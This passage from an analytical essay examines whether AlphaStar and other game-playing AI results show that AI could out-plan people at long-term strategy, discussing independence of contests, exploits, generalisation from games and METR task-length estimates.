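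This player never has to think beyond the current contest. Someone watching 1,001 contests might credit the result to a long-term plan, even though the player had only a slight advantage in each one. MaNa remarked that AlphaStar came out ahead whenever the two armies were of similar size. That would fit this explanation, although a StarCraft game has far fewer than 1,001 battles.

The calculation depends on the contests being independent, which they aren't if the player has a weakness that affects all of them. The raids that beat AlphaStar exploited such a weakness. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the opponent knows an exploit, and that the player wins 40% of contests if so and 55% otherwise. The average is still 52%. The player has about a 68% chance of winning the majority of 101 contests, which is slightly better than before, but only about 80% with 1,001. Adding more contests doesn't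 help beyond that point, because the player will almost certainly lose if the opponent knows the exploit.

Contests also aren't independent when winning one makes it easier to win the next, as when the survivors of a StarCraft battle fight in the next one. In the extreme case, whoever wins the first contest wins all the others, and the player's overall chance of winning is just 52%. The chance is also 52% if one contest matters more than all the rest together, as when a country can win a thousand minor disputes but lose everything in one war.

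An opponent may also have some choice about which contests to fight. A StarCraft player who is worse at battles can try to avoid them and build a larger economy. Winning these contests may also not count towards the final result, as with OpenAI Five's kills against paiN Gaming.

Barak and Edelman could also reply that people can use AI tools. If those tools are equally good at short contests, the 52% falls to 50%, and no number of repetitions will give either side an advantage. How well this works depends on how much control people want to keep. They will be slower than a system that acts alone if they approve every action, and they will have to trust the tools if they don't. The games provide no evidence about this, because MaNa and the other human players had no AI help.

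### How far can we generalise from games?

StarCraft, Dota and Diplomacy have fixed rules and finish within hours, and a computer can play them over and over. DeepMind trained its first AlphaStar agents for 14 days, and each played up to 200 years of StarCraft in that time. At ten minutes a game, that is more than ten million games. In the same 200 years, a company could try a ten-year strategy only 20 times, and its competitors and available technology would keep changing.

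The agents' success at strategy in games may be weak evidence of what they could do elsewhere. AlphaStar could learn which opening plans work well by trying huge numbers of them and seeing who won, but a government can't refight a war to find out which alliance to make. An AI system making that choice would have to learn from history, from simulations that may be wrong, or from general reasoning, and AlphaStar's results don't show that an AI system could do this.

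DeepMind was more hopeful, suggesting that AlphaStar's ability to make predictions over very long sequences could be useful in weather forecasting and climate modelling. Better methods might well improve forecasts, but if Barak and Edelman are right about weather, they would face the same limit on how far ahead anyone can predict it.

The agents' failures are also hard to generalise from. AlphaStar couldn't learn anything new during a match, look up how other players had dealt with raids, or ask for advice, but a more general system could do all three. People also get much less practice at real-world strategy than professional gamers get at their games. MaNa had played StarCraft for years before he faced AlphaStar, but few leaders have fought more than one or two wars. AI might outdo people more easily at a kind of strategy in which nobody has much experience.

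Korzekwa notes that StarCraft's designers balanced the game so that no single strategy dominates and results don't depend too heavily on luck. The real world isn't balanced this way, so a clever planner might discover something like a new weapon that gives it an overwhelming advantage. That would make long-term intelligence more valuable than it is in StarCraft. But luck also plays a larger part in real conflicts, which would make long-term intelligence less valuable. We don't know which effect is stronger, so the games provide little evidence about whether AI would have an advantage over decades.

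More recent evidence comes from outside games. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March reduced its figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, about the most that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

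This growth weakens the argument that AI can't learn to do long tasks, but it doesn't show that AI would out-plan a rival. METR measures how reliably a system finishes tasks when no opponent is trying to stop it. Barak and Edelman would also count most 16-hour software tasks as short-term, because someone can check the result as soon as the work is done.
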